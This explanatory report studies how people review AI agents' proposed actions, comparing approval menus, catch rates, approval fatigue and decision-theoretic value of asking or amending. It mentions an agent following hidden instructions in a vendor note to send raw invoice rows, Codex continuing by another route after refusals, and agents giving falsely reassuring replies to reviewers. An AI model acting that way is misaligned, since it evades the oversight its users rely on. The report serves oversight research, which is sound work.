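# Response options for human reviewers of AI agent actions: approving, blocking, amending, asking and releasing under conditions

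## How an agent's action reaches a reviewer, and what the reviewer can answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine a language model with other software to call and run external tools. A tool can be almost anything the software lets the model operate, such as a search engine, an email account, a command line or a database. Each action is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as "delete" and a list of records.

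Some tool calls do damage that is hard to repair, so many agent products stop before the consequential ones and ask a person. The point where the agent must wait is an approval gate, the person who answers is the reviewer, and the answers the reviewer may give form the response menu. Often the menu offers only a two-way verdict, in which the reviewer either approves the call, and it runs as proposed, or blocks it. People who review proposals for a living, such as the staff of a building authority, usually have more options. Few studies have varied the menu and held everything else fixed, so it is mostly an open question whether a longer menu would help reviewers of agents catch more harm or block useful work less often.

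### From proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a company's customer database. The agent judges 4,000 records dormant and proposes to delete them.

At this point nothing has happened to the database. The model has produced text that names the delete tool and the records, and software outside the model determines what happens next. In the toolkit covered by OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, then passes the pending call and a saved copy of the run's state to the application. The application collects an approval or a rejection, for example of a customer-service agent's proposal to cancel an order, and the same run continues from the saved state. Because the application can store that state, the answer may come much later.

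Many calls never reach a gate. Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works in a terminal, searches and reads files without asking but needs approval for commands that could change the system, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. Under the default settings in the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. A call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool is labelled "destructive". So the 4,000-record deletion would be certain to stop for approval only if the database tool's builder had applied that label.

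An approval gate can also let through an action that the reviewer rejected. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes how developers using that agent-building toolkit can attach a test to a tool so that only some calls pause for approval. The software runs the test again when the agent resumes. If the test no longer requires a pause, the tool runs whatever the reviewer answered. For example, if a test pauses deletions only outside office hours, a deletion that paused overnight would go ahead even if the reviewer rejected it at ten the next morning. The guide therefore tells developers that the test must give the same result for the same call.

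Approval prompts vary widely in how much they show the reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, 15 of which request approval while the agent is working. ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus, a general-purpose agent, show little more than a request to allow the action. The coding agent Claude Code shows the raw command. Some systems add an explanation of the risk, and some show the old and new text side by side when a file is changed. Prompts to approve a single command, the most common kind in production, show the least information. The fuller displays mostly accompany file edits and whole plans.

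A raw command gives a reviewer little information about a deletion. In one of LangChain's examples, the user asks the agent to delete old records, and the reviewer gets a database command that removes every record more than 30 days old. The reviewer isn't shown how many records that covers or anything about them. In a table of customers, the command would delete someone who signed up last year and placed an order yesterday. A reviewer who can read database commands might notice this, but many people would not. The figure of 4,000 might appear only afterwards, when the tool reports how many rows it has deleted.

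The tool's design also determines how many decisions the reviewer must make. LangChain requires a separate decision for every paused call, so deleting 4,000 records would take 4,000 decisions if the tool deletes one record at a time, but only one if it accepts a list.

Once the user answers, the tool either runs and returns its result to the agent, or does not run and the agent receives a message that the user refused, with the reason if the user gave one. The agent then carries on with its task. A block stops the call, but the agent can still propose something else.

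### Six answers to one deletion

Applied to the 4,000 records, the answers that a reviewer could in principle give come out like this:

- Approve: the agent deletes all 4,000.
- Block: the agent deletes none of them.
- Amend: the reviewer takes 600 customers with open invoices off the list, and the agent deletes the other 3,400.
- Return for correction: the reviewer refuses this list, explains that customers with open invoices aren't dormant, and invites a new one.
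- Request for information: the reviewer holds the decision until the agent has reported how many of the 4,000 placed an order in the past two years.
- Conditional release: the deletion goes ahead, provided that staff can restore any of the records for the next 30 days.

A reviewer can also issue a standing rule that covers a whole class of actions in advance, such as "always allow deletions in this database". The reviewer is then mainly choosing not to be asked next time, rather than judging whether these 4,000 records should be deleted.

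A two-way verdict might weaken review, as the numbers in the third line show. If 3,400 records are dormant and 600 are not, a reviewer who can only approve or block must either let 600 bad deletions through or hold up 3,400 good ones. The first error lowers the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that review stops or makes harmless. The second is a false block, a harmless and useful action that review stops.

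But this argument assumes that the reviewer knows which 600 are wrong. A reviewer who can't tell gains nothing from being able to edit the list, and might gain a lot from being able to ask about it. The argument also understates what a reviewer can do with only two buttons. In a chat product, the user can block the deletion and then type a new instruction, which is close to returning it for correction.

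### What agent products offer

Wang and colleagues sort the menus they found into five types.

| Type of menu | What the reviewer can answer | Examples, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default |
| Two-way with memory | Allow or deny, with the choice to make the answer last | Claude Code, Copilot CLI |
| Three-way | Approve, edit or reject | LangChain |
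| Tiered | Allow, warn, require a "step-up" (usually a further identity check) or deny | Cursor's administrator settings |
| Approve with feedback | Approve, with comments or changes attached | Devin's plan reviews, Microsoft Agent Framework |

The two-way menu with memory is the most common in production. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, so their survey is evidence of what vendors offer, but not of which answers people pick or whether the longer menus lead to better decisions.

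Options that save the reviewer's answer, such as "always allow", make the menu longer, but the reviewer can still only approve or block the action on the 4,000 records. Saved answers spare people the repeated prompts that they learn to click through (approval fatigue), though each "always allow" expands what the agent may do without asking.

Documentation from later in 2026 shows the same pattern. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, for an agent on a data platform, lists four answers: allow once, allow for the session, always allow, and reject. The agent prompts before actions such as running a database command, and "always allow" turns off the prompt for that tool on that machine. A reviewer who chose it for a harmless query could therefore have approved a later deletion without seeing it. In Copilot CLI, GitHub lets users approve a tool once, for the session, or permanently within one code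 repository, and provides a command that clears saved approvals for the current location. The code editor VS Code allows even narrower standing approvals. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user can approve an exact command or every command that begins the same way, a single web host, or a single file, and approving a site does not cover its subdomains. These options control how far an approval extends, but they offer little to a reviewer who wants to answer something other than yes or no.

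Toolkits for building agents offer more varied menus. LangChain has gone from the three-way menu in the survey to four decisions. Approve runs the call. Edit runs it with different arguments and, by default, tells the agent that a reviewer changed it. Reject skips the call and can include a reason. Respond also skips the call, but returns the reviewer's words as if they were the tool's result, which suits a tool meant to ask the user something. LangChain warns against using respond to refuse an action, because the agent receives the words as a successful result. If a reviewer used it to answer the deletion with "No, leave them alone", the agent might carry on as though the records were gone.

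The developer chooses which of the four responses a reviewer can give for each tool. In LangChain's sample configuration, the tool that writes files allows all four, while the tool that runs database commands allows only approve and reject. Under these settings, a reviewer would have only those two options for the 4,000-record deletion.

Anthropic lists six ways to answer a request in its Claude Agent SDK toolkit: approve, approve with changes, approve and remember, reject, suggest an alternative, and redirect the agent with a new instruction. For the tool call itself, the application either allows the call, with the original or altered arguments, or denies it with a message. "Reject" and "suggest an alternative" are both denials, so only the wording of the message distinguishes blocking an action from returning it for correction. The sample program asks the user for y or n and treats anything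 except y as a denial. A developer who copies it gives users only those two answers, though Anthropic suggests building something richer.

The set of responses open to a reviewer can also shrink. VS Code has let users edit a call's arguments in the confirmation box before allowing it. According to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, the general and terminal confirmations are now read-only, and a user who wants different arguments should reject the call and tell the agent what to change. Users can still edit arguments for some tools that come with extensions, and in an older agent-running component, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. For most calls in VS Code, then, returning the call for correction is replacing amending it.

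Two of the six answers are almost absent from these menus. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* uses the phrase "request for information" for a pause in which an automated workflow collects input from human reviewers. The clarifying questions in Anthropic's toolkit also go from agent to user, up to four at a time with two to four options each. Neither feature lets a reviewer ask the agent a question while the deletion waits. The closest option is to reject the call and write the question in the reason.

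Reviewers have only partial forms of conditional release. The older VS Code component splits a web request into two approvals, one for contacting the site and a later one for adding its content to the conversation. Anthropic's "approve with changes" lets a reviewer add constraints to a call. None of the menus described here has a button for approving an action on the condition that the agent keeps a backup.

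Reviewers can respond to an action before it happens only if the agent stops to ask them, and Michael and Roesner found that some agents did not. They tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. With "needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser log marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve in advance. In its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, they found no way to approve or deny anything. These findings come from walkthroughs of closed products that change often, so they may not describe the current versions.

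Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems from the research literature, separate from the 21 products above. Only three ask the user to decide on each action as it comes up, and five predict the user's wishes from context without asking for any rules. Researchers have mostly worked on rules fixed ahead of time, which is one reason evidence on the answers reviewers can give has to come partly from outside computing.

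### Institutions that review proposals for a living

In prior authorization, a health insurer decides before a treatment whether it will pay for it. A local authority grants a building permit after checking the plans against its rules, and an environmental permit allows a factory or similar site to emit or discharge pollutants within limits. A drug regulator decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and for which uses. The staff who make these decisions judge a proposal before it takes effect, as an agent's reviewer does, and they can commonly ask for more evidence, send the proposal back or attach conditions. These kinds of review have also existed long enough for there to be records of what happened after the decisions.

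An authority typically takes days or much longer over a case, while the user of a coding agent often spends a few seconds on a prompt. That gap is partly a design choice. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers running agents on its infrastructure, describes gates that can wait for months or years. Its sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, escalates after a day, and can let the request lapse after seven days. But more time does not by itself give the reviewer more possible answers. The guide's sample table for logging decisions accepts only two values, approved and rejected.

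Permit authorities employ trained staff who check proposals against written criteria and have no stake in the building. The person asked to approve an agent's action is often an ordinary user, and often the same person who requested the work, so they have a stake in seeing it finished.

Agents also differ from other applicants in their legal rights. A builder or a drug company commonly has a right to reasons for a refusal and to some form of appeal. An agent has no legal rights, so a reviewer can reject its action without explanation. Some of the longer menus of answers in permitting therefore exist to treat applicants fairly, and their survival is weak evidence that they catch more harm. These institutions are most useful for showing how each answer works and where it goes wrong. Measuring the size of any effect on agents would require tests on agents.

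## What reviewers catch when they can only approve or block

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding agent, reports a test of how well people review an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

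Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions and allows or blocks them without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

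The classifier could also only approve or block, so that limit can't explain the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the classifier's 89%. A clearly dangerous command just needs blocking, which every tester could do. Most apparently either didn't read the prompt or didn't mind what happened in a test environment. Being able to edit the command or ask about it would have helped them only if the extra options made them look harder, which the study didn't test.

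Anthropic used these figures to justify making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which it did a week after the post. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably more careless than someone working on a real customer database. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and the group that reached 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked fastest.

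Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands that the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect catch rate but got no work done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an older estimate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. That second sample is small, but its cases are closer than planted commands to what reviewers meet in practice. The developer Simon Willison, in a 2026 post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

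Its data from real use support the same conclusion, though more weakly. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and because the comparison wasn't randomized, the two groups may have involved different work.

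*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who answered a prompt for every action refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, so the 13.6% figure does not hold for all human reviewers.

### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects approval fatigue to older research on automation. People handle routine decisions with quick, habitual judgement and don't easily switch to slow reasoning mid-task.

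For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said of the time after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

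These are self-reports, and people probably overstate their care. The survey does suggest that attention isn't always low, since 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have prompted that extra care. Either the testers were unusually indifferent, or people intend to look harder at dangerous requests but fail to notice when one arrives.

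The closest evidence on whether a longer response menu would keep reviewers alert comes from code review on GitHub, where a reviewer can approve a proposed change, request changes, or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten proposed changes from coding agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Requests for changes, which amount to returning the work for correction, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, although the option was available throughout.

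Approvals of the agents' code rose even though reviewers had three responses to choose from. The code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They lean towards habituation because comments on specific lines fell by 22%, but reviewers would also have less to comment on in better code. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general but fits either explanation. The median wait before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so workload may also have contributed.

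### Why users reject more plans than commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The response options might explain the difference, since a plan seems to invite a fuller reply than a single action does.

Response options do differ, and reviewers of plans can already return them for correction or amend them. Anthropic's guide to permission modes describes a planning mode in which the agent studies the code and writes a plan. The agent normally doesn't change the source files until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

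Reviewers have fewer ways to respond to a single command. The dialog that Anthropic documents lets the user allow or deny it and, on most prompts, attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If the user comments on a "no", the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on working. A "no" without a comment normally stops the agent. A comment on a "yes" reaches the agent only after the action has run. If the command deletes customer records, "yes, but leave out customers with open invoices" would arrive after those customers' records had been deleted.

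Both dialogs therefore let a user refuse and say why, but they differ in many ways besides their menus. Plans come up less often. They are written in prose, cover a whole task, and arrive at a natural pause before the agent has built anything. Plans probably also warrant rejection more often, because there are many reasonable ways to restructure a program and the user may want a particular one, whereas a command to run the tests is nearly always fine. If only 3% of commands were unwanted, even a careful reviewer would reject only 3% of them.

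"No, keep planning" presumably counts as a rejection even when the user likes most of the plan and wants one step changed. Much of the 39% could therefore be requests for revision, which users would have had to turn into approvals or blocks if those were the only options. Testing how the available options affect reviewers' decisions would require showing the same proposals to randomly assigned groups of reviewers, each with a different set of options.

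*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives another reason why plans get more attention. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on the plan, because changing a design takes less effort than repairing code afterwards. They questioned the agent's choices, corrected them, and sometimes wrote a crucial piece of code themselves for the agent to build on.

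Some reviewers then assumed that the plan accurately described what the agent had done, and judged the plan instead of the work. This saves effort but is risky. A plan to remove dormant customers from a database can be sensible even if 600 of the 4,000 records listed for removal have open invoices. The interviews date from mid-2025 and concern fairly small tasks, so they provide little evidence about agents that now run for hours, whose actions could differ more from their plans.

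### How users get rid of the prompts

Many users deal with approval fatigue by turning off some approval requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one standing rule that let shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, such as allowing every command that starts Python. It isn't clear whether these last two shares are of all users or only of those with rules.

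In practice, a rule that allows an agent to run any Python code is hardly narrower than one that allows everything. The agent can write a short program that deletes 4,000 records and run it without an approval prompt. Auto mode therefore ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Others switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had tried a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Any estimate of how well people review prompts leaves out actions that had no prompt.

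*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, links this habit to damage. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little (some involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people seldom file a report when nothing has gone wrong.

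Users who stop approving each step may still be supervising. In Anthropic's own usage research, summarized in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works for a long task that is drifting off course, but not for a deletion that takes half a second. A developer may also click "always allow" without thinking it through. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the user wants in future.

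### Better information, same two answers

If reviewers miss things because the prompt tells them too little, a better prompt might help without adding response options. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers who could only approve or deny. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about harmful ones, for 960 in total.

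Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if they know where the file's contents came from.

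The simplest display gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action. One statement above the buttons gave their combined effect: the action would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The display didn't indicate whether this would break the rules.

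| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

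Reviewers' catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%, even though they could only approve or block throughout. Most of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. The further gain from organizing those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals with the organized display than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

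So a poor display can account for much of the apparent weakness of letting reviewers only approve or block. If the prompt already shows that the file contains raw invoice rows, the reviewer doesn't need an option to ask. But someone has to decide in advance which facts to show, and even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The study doesn't show whether those reviewers would have asked a useful question if given the option.

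It also gave reviewers unusually good conditions. Half of the requests were harmful, reviewing was the volunteers' only job, and they had 12 decisions to make instead of hundreds. Even with the plainest display, their catch rate was more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. When harmful requests are rare, fatigue may well cancel much of the benefit of a better display, because the consequence statement only helps reviewers who read it.

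### What a wrong block costs

The table's third column shows that reviewers with the fullest display blocked 17 of 120 harmless requests, against 10 of 120 with the plainest. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if it's real, it could matter when harmful requests are rare. If only 10 in every 1,000 requests were harmful, then at the study's rates, moving from the plainest display to the fullest would stop about three more harmful actions and block about 58 more harmless ones. This is only an illustration, because real reviewers would probably approve more requests of both kinds if harm were that rare. Whether the fullest display is worth using depends on how serious a false block is.

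Wrongly blocking a coding agent's action often does little harm. When the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, a false block therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software escalates to the user.

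The same persistence makes a justified block less final. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several of its requests were refused, Codex stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route did what the refusals were meant to prevent. When a reviewer blocks an agent from reading a password file, the agent has to guess whether the reviewer means "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Better information about the action wouldn't make up for the lack of that option.

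Sometimes the work can't wait for a retry. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomized trial of a near-absolute block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering software normally warns the prescriber, but it warns about so many things that doctors learn to ignore it. In the trial, the software refused the order unless the prescriber certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop".

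The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted an alert as successful if the prescriber didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the block, 111 of 194 alerts were successful (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 without it (13.5%).

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the group with the block had gone without a drug they needed (warfarin for two, the antibiotic for the other two) until the delay was noticed. None were harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

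The measure of success couldn't have revealed the problem, because it counted an order as a success if nobody placed it again within ten minutes, whether the prescriber had rightly abandoned it or the patient urgently needed it. Figures for dangerous commands stopped, such as Anthropic's 89%, have the same flaw unless someone also counts the useful actions that the reviewer or classifier stopped.

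The trial is an imperfect parallel because the software blocked what a trained doctor proposed, and the doctor could insist, whereas a person reviewing an agent usually has the last word. Most prescribing alerts also do more good than this one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It mentions the four delays as an exception, along with a rise in surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic use in heart surgery.

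After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals relied on phone calls from pharmacists to settle whether a prescription should change. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason, such as certain patients with HIV.

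## When a third answer leads to better decisions

A pharmacist can phone the doctor about a risky prescription instead of filling or refusing it. The call takes up two people's time, so it's worth making only if such calls change what happens to enough patients. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions faces the same trade-off with any answer other than approving or blocking, and can use simple arithmetic to work out when the extra effort is justified.

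### The threshold for approving

Suppose a good action is worth +10, a harmful one −90, and a blocked one 0. These numbers are invented, but harm often does outweigh benefit by a lot. Tidying a customer database might save someone an afternoon, while deleting the wrong customers might take weeks to put right. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful. On average, approving is worth

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

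This is above zero only if p is below 0.10. A reviewer who can only approve or block should therefore approve when the chance of harm is under 10% and block when it's over. More generally, the threshold is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss. If the loss were 990 instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 1%.

At p = 0.08 the reviewer should approve, but approval is worth only 2.0 on average. Of 100 such actions, the 92 good ones gain 920 in total and the 8 harmful ones lose 720. A reviewer who knew which were harmful would approve the 92, block the 8, and average 9.2. Finding out whether an action is harmful is therefore worth at most 7.2 per action, the difference between the two averages.

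### What the other answers are worth

Say that each of the other answers costs 1 in time and effort, and that p is still 0.08.

The reviewer could ask a question and block the action if the reply looks bad. Suppose the question exposes 80% of harmful actions but also raises a false alarm on 10% of good ones. Out of 100 actions, 82.8 good ones and 1.6 harmful ones go ahead on average. The value per action is 8.28 − 1.44 − 1 = 5.84, almost three times that of approving. The reply helps because it moves the chance of harm well away from the threshold, to 41% after a bad reply or about 2% after a good one.

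The reviewer could also amend the action, for example by limiting the deletion to customers who have been inactive for five years. If this keeps 8 of the 10 points of benefit and cuts the loss from 90 to 9, the value is (0.92 × 8) − (0.08 × 9) − 1 = 5.64. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the original list was harmful, but a mistake would now do much less harm.

The value of a conditional release depends on q, the share of harmful actions that the condition catches and fully reverses. Each harmful action it misses still causes a loss of 90, so the value is 9.2 − 7.2(1 − q) − 1, or 1.0 + 7.2q. This is higher than the value of plain approval if q is above about 0.14, so even a weak safeguard is worth adding to an action that the reviewer would have approved anyway.

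The ranking changes with the chance of harm:

| Answer | p = 0.01 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 9.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Amend | 6.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Release under a condition that catches 50% | 8.5 | 4.6 | −2.0 |
| Release under a condition that catches 90% | 8.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

At p = 0.01, plain approval is the best answer, because even a perfect reply to a question would be worth only 0.9, which is less than the loss from asking. With these numbers, asking beats both approving and blocking when p is between about 0.03 and 0.30. The practical value of a longer menu of responses therefore depends on how many actions fall in that range. Most commands that a coding agent asks its user to approve probably fall outside it.

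### How a weak condition spoils a correct block

If a reviewer can only approve or block, blocking is the right choice at p = 0.20, because approving would lose 10 on average. A conditional release is worth −11 + 18q, so it is better than blocking only if q is above about 0.61.

The same condition can improve one decision and make another worse. Suppose staff can restore deleted customers for 30 days, but half of the wrongly deleted ones go unnoticed until they next place an order, months later. The condition then catches 50% of the harm. Attaching it to an action with an 8% chance of harm raises the action's average value from 2.0 to 4.6. Attaching it to one with a 20% chance lets through an action that the reviewer should have blocked, which loses 2.0 on average. Riskier actions need conditions that catch more of the harm, and an action with a 50% chance of harm would need one that catches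 91%.

Reviewers are most tempted to attach a condition when they feel uneasy about approving an action, which is also when a weak condition does the most damage.

### Chow, Wald and the value of information

Engineers met a version of this problem when they built machines to sort inputs into classes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should decline to classify an input and leave it for someone else. Chow called this "rejecting" the input, but it means declining to decide, not blocking. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule that a machine should decline when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss from declining.

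Suppose a machine chooses between two classes, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and c for declining to answer. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no if it's below c, and decline in between. With c = 0.2, it declines between 0.2 and 0.8. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) states that the penalty for declining must be higher than for a correct answer and lower than for a mistake. With only two classes, declining is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half that for a mistake, because choosing the more likely class is wrong at most half the time.

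In the agent example, declining could mean passing the action to an expert who always judges correctly, with a loss of 1 for each referral. A wrong block carries a loss of 10 and a wrong approval a loss of 90, so the reviewer should refer any action whose chance of harm is between about 1.1% and 90%. The range is wide because the loss from a referral is small compared with the loss from a mistake.

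A reviewer can follow this rule knowing only whether the action is safe, harmful or in the middle. An exact probability isn't needed, because a 20% and a 40% chance of harm lead to the same answer. But a misjudgement that crosses a boundary leads to a worse decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If a reviewer thinks the chance of harm is 2% when it's really 8%, they will approve without asking and give up 3.84.

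In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test in which an inspector, after each observation, accepts the batch, rejects it, or draws another item. A reviewer could check the 4,000 records this way. Suppose the list is either sound, with 1% of its records wrong, or bad, with 15% wrong (600 records). The reviewer opens records at random and keeps a running ratio of how much better the records so far fit a bad list than a sound one. The ratio starts at 1. Each wrong record multiplies it by 15, and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.86.

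If the reviewer accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, Wald's limits for the likelihood ratio are 19 and 1/19. Twenty correct records in a row bring the ratio below 1/19, and the reviewer approves. Two wrong records among the first 18 bring it above 19, and the reviewer blocks. After a single wrong record, the reviewer keeps reading. About 20 records can be enough to decide on 4,000, provided the prompt lets the reviewer open them, which a raw database command doesn't.

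Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much knowing a fact improves the expected result of a decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to agents that must choose between acting on a vague request and interrupting the user to clarify it. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user, so an agent asks more readily when the stakes are high.

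*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether agents ask people for the right facts. A solver computes how much worse a plan could turn out if the agent never learned a particular fact. The test also includes facts that make no difference to the best plan, because a good agent shouldn't ask about everything. At an approval gate, the person would be questioning the agent instead, but the principle still applies. A reviewer who wants to know how many of the 4,000 customers ordered something in the past two years should have some idea of what number would make them block the deletion. If no number would, asking adds a loss of 1 without improving the decision.

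### Why extra answers can't hurt an ideal reviewer

An ideal reviewer weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each answer and picks the best. Adding answers can't make that reviewer worse off, because they can ignore any that don't improve on the ones they already had.

So if a longer menu leads to worse decisions, the reviewer or the situation must fall short of the ideal in some way. Limited attention is the obvious candidate. Suppose that having more answers to consider causes a loss of 0.1 per prompt, or 100 over 1,000 prompts. At p = 0.08, a good question gains 3.84 over approving, so about 26 of the 1,000 prompts would have to be that risky to offset the loss.

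False information can do more damage. If the agent gives a reassuring reply about every harmful action, and the question still raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones, a reviewer who trusts the replies at p = 0.20 loses 11.8 on average, compared with 0 from blocking without asking. The loss occurs because false reassurance leads the reviewer to approve harmful actions they would otherwise have blocked.

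An unenforced condition has much the same effect. A reviewer who believes that a condition catches 90% of harm expects to gain 5.2 at p = 0.20, but loses 11 if nobody carries it out. Records of permits and drug approvals are the place to check how often real authorities enforce their conditions. Proposers may also adapt to the available responses, for example by asking for more than they need once they learn that reviewers trim requests.

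### Jurors with and without a middle verdict

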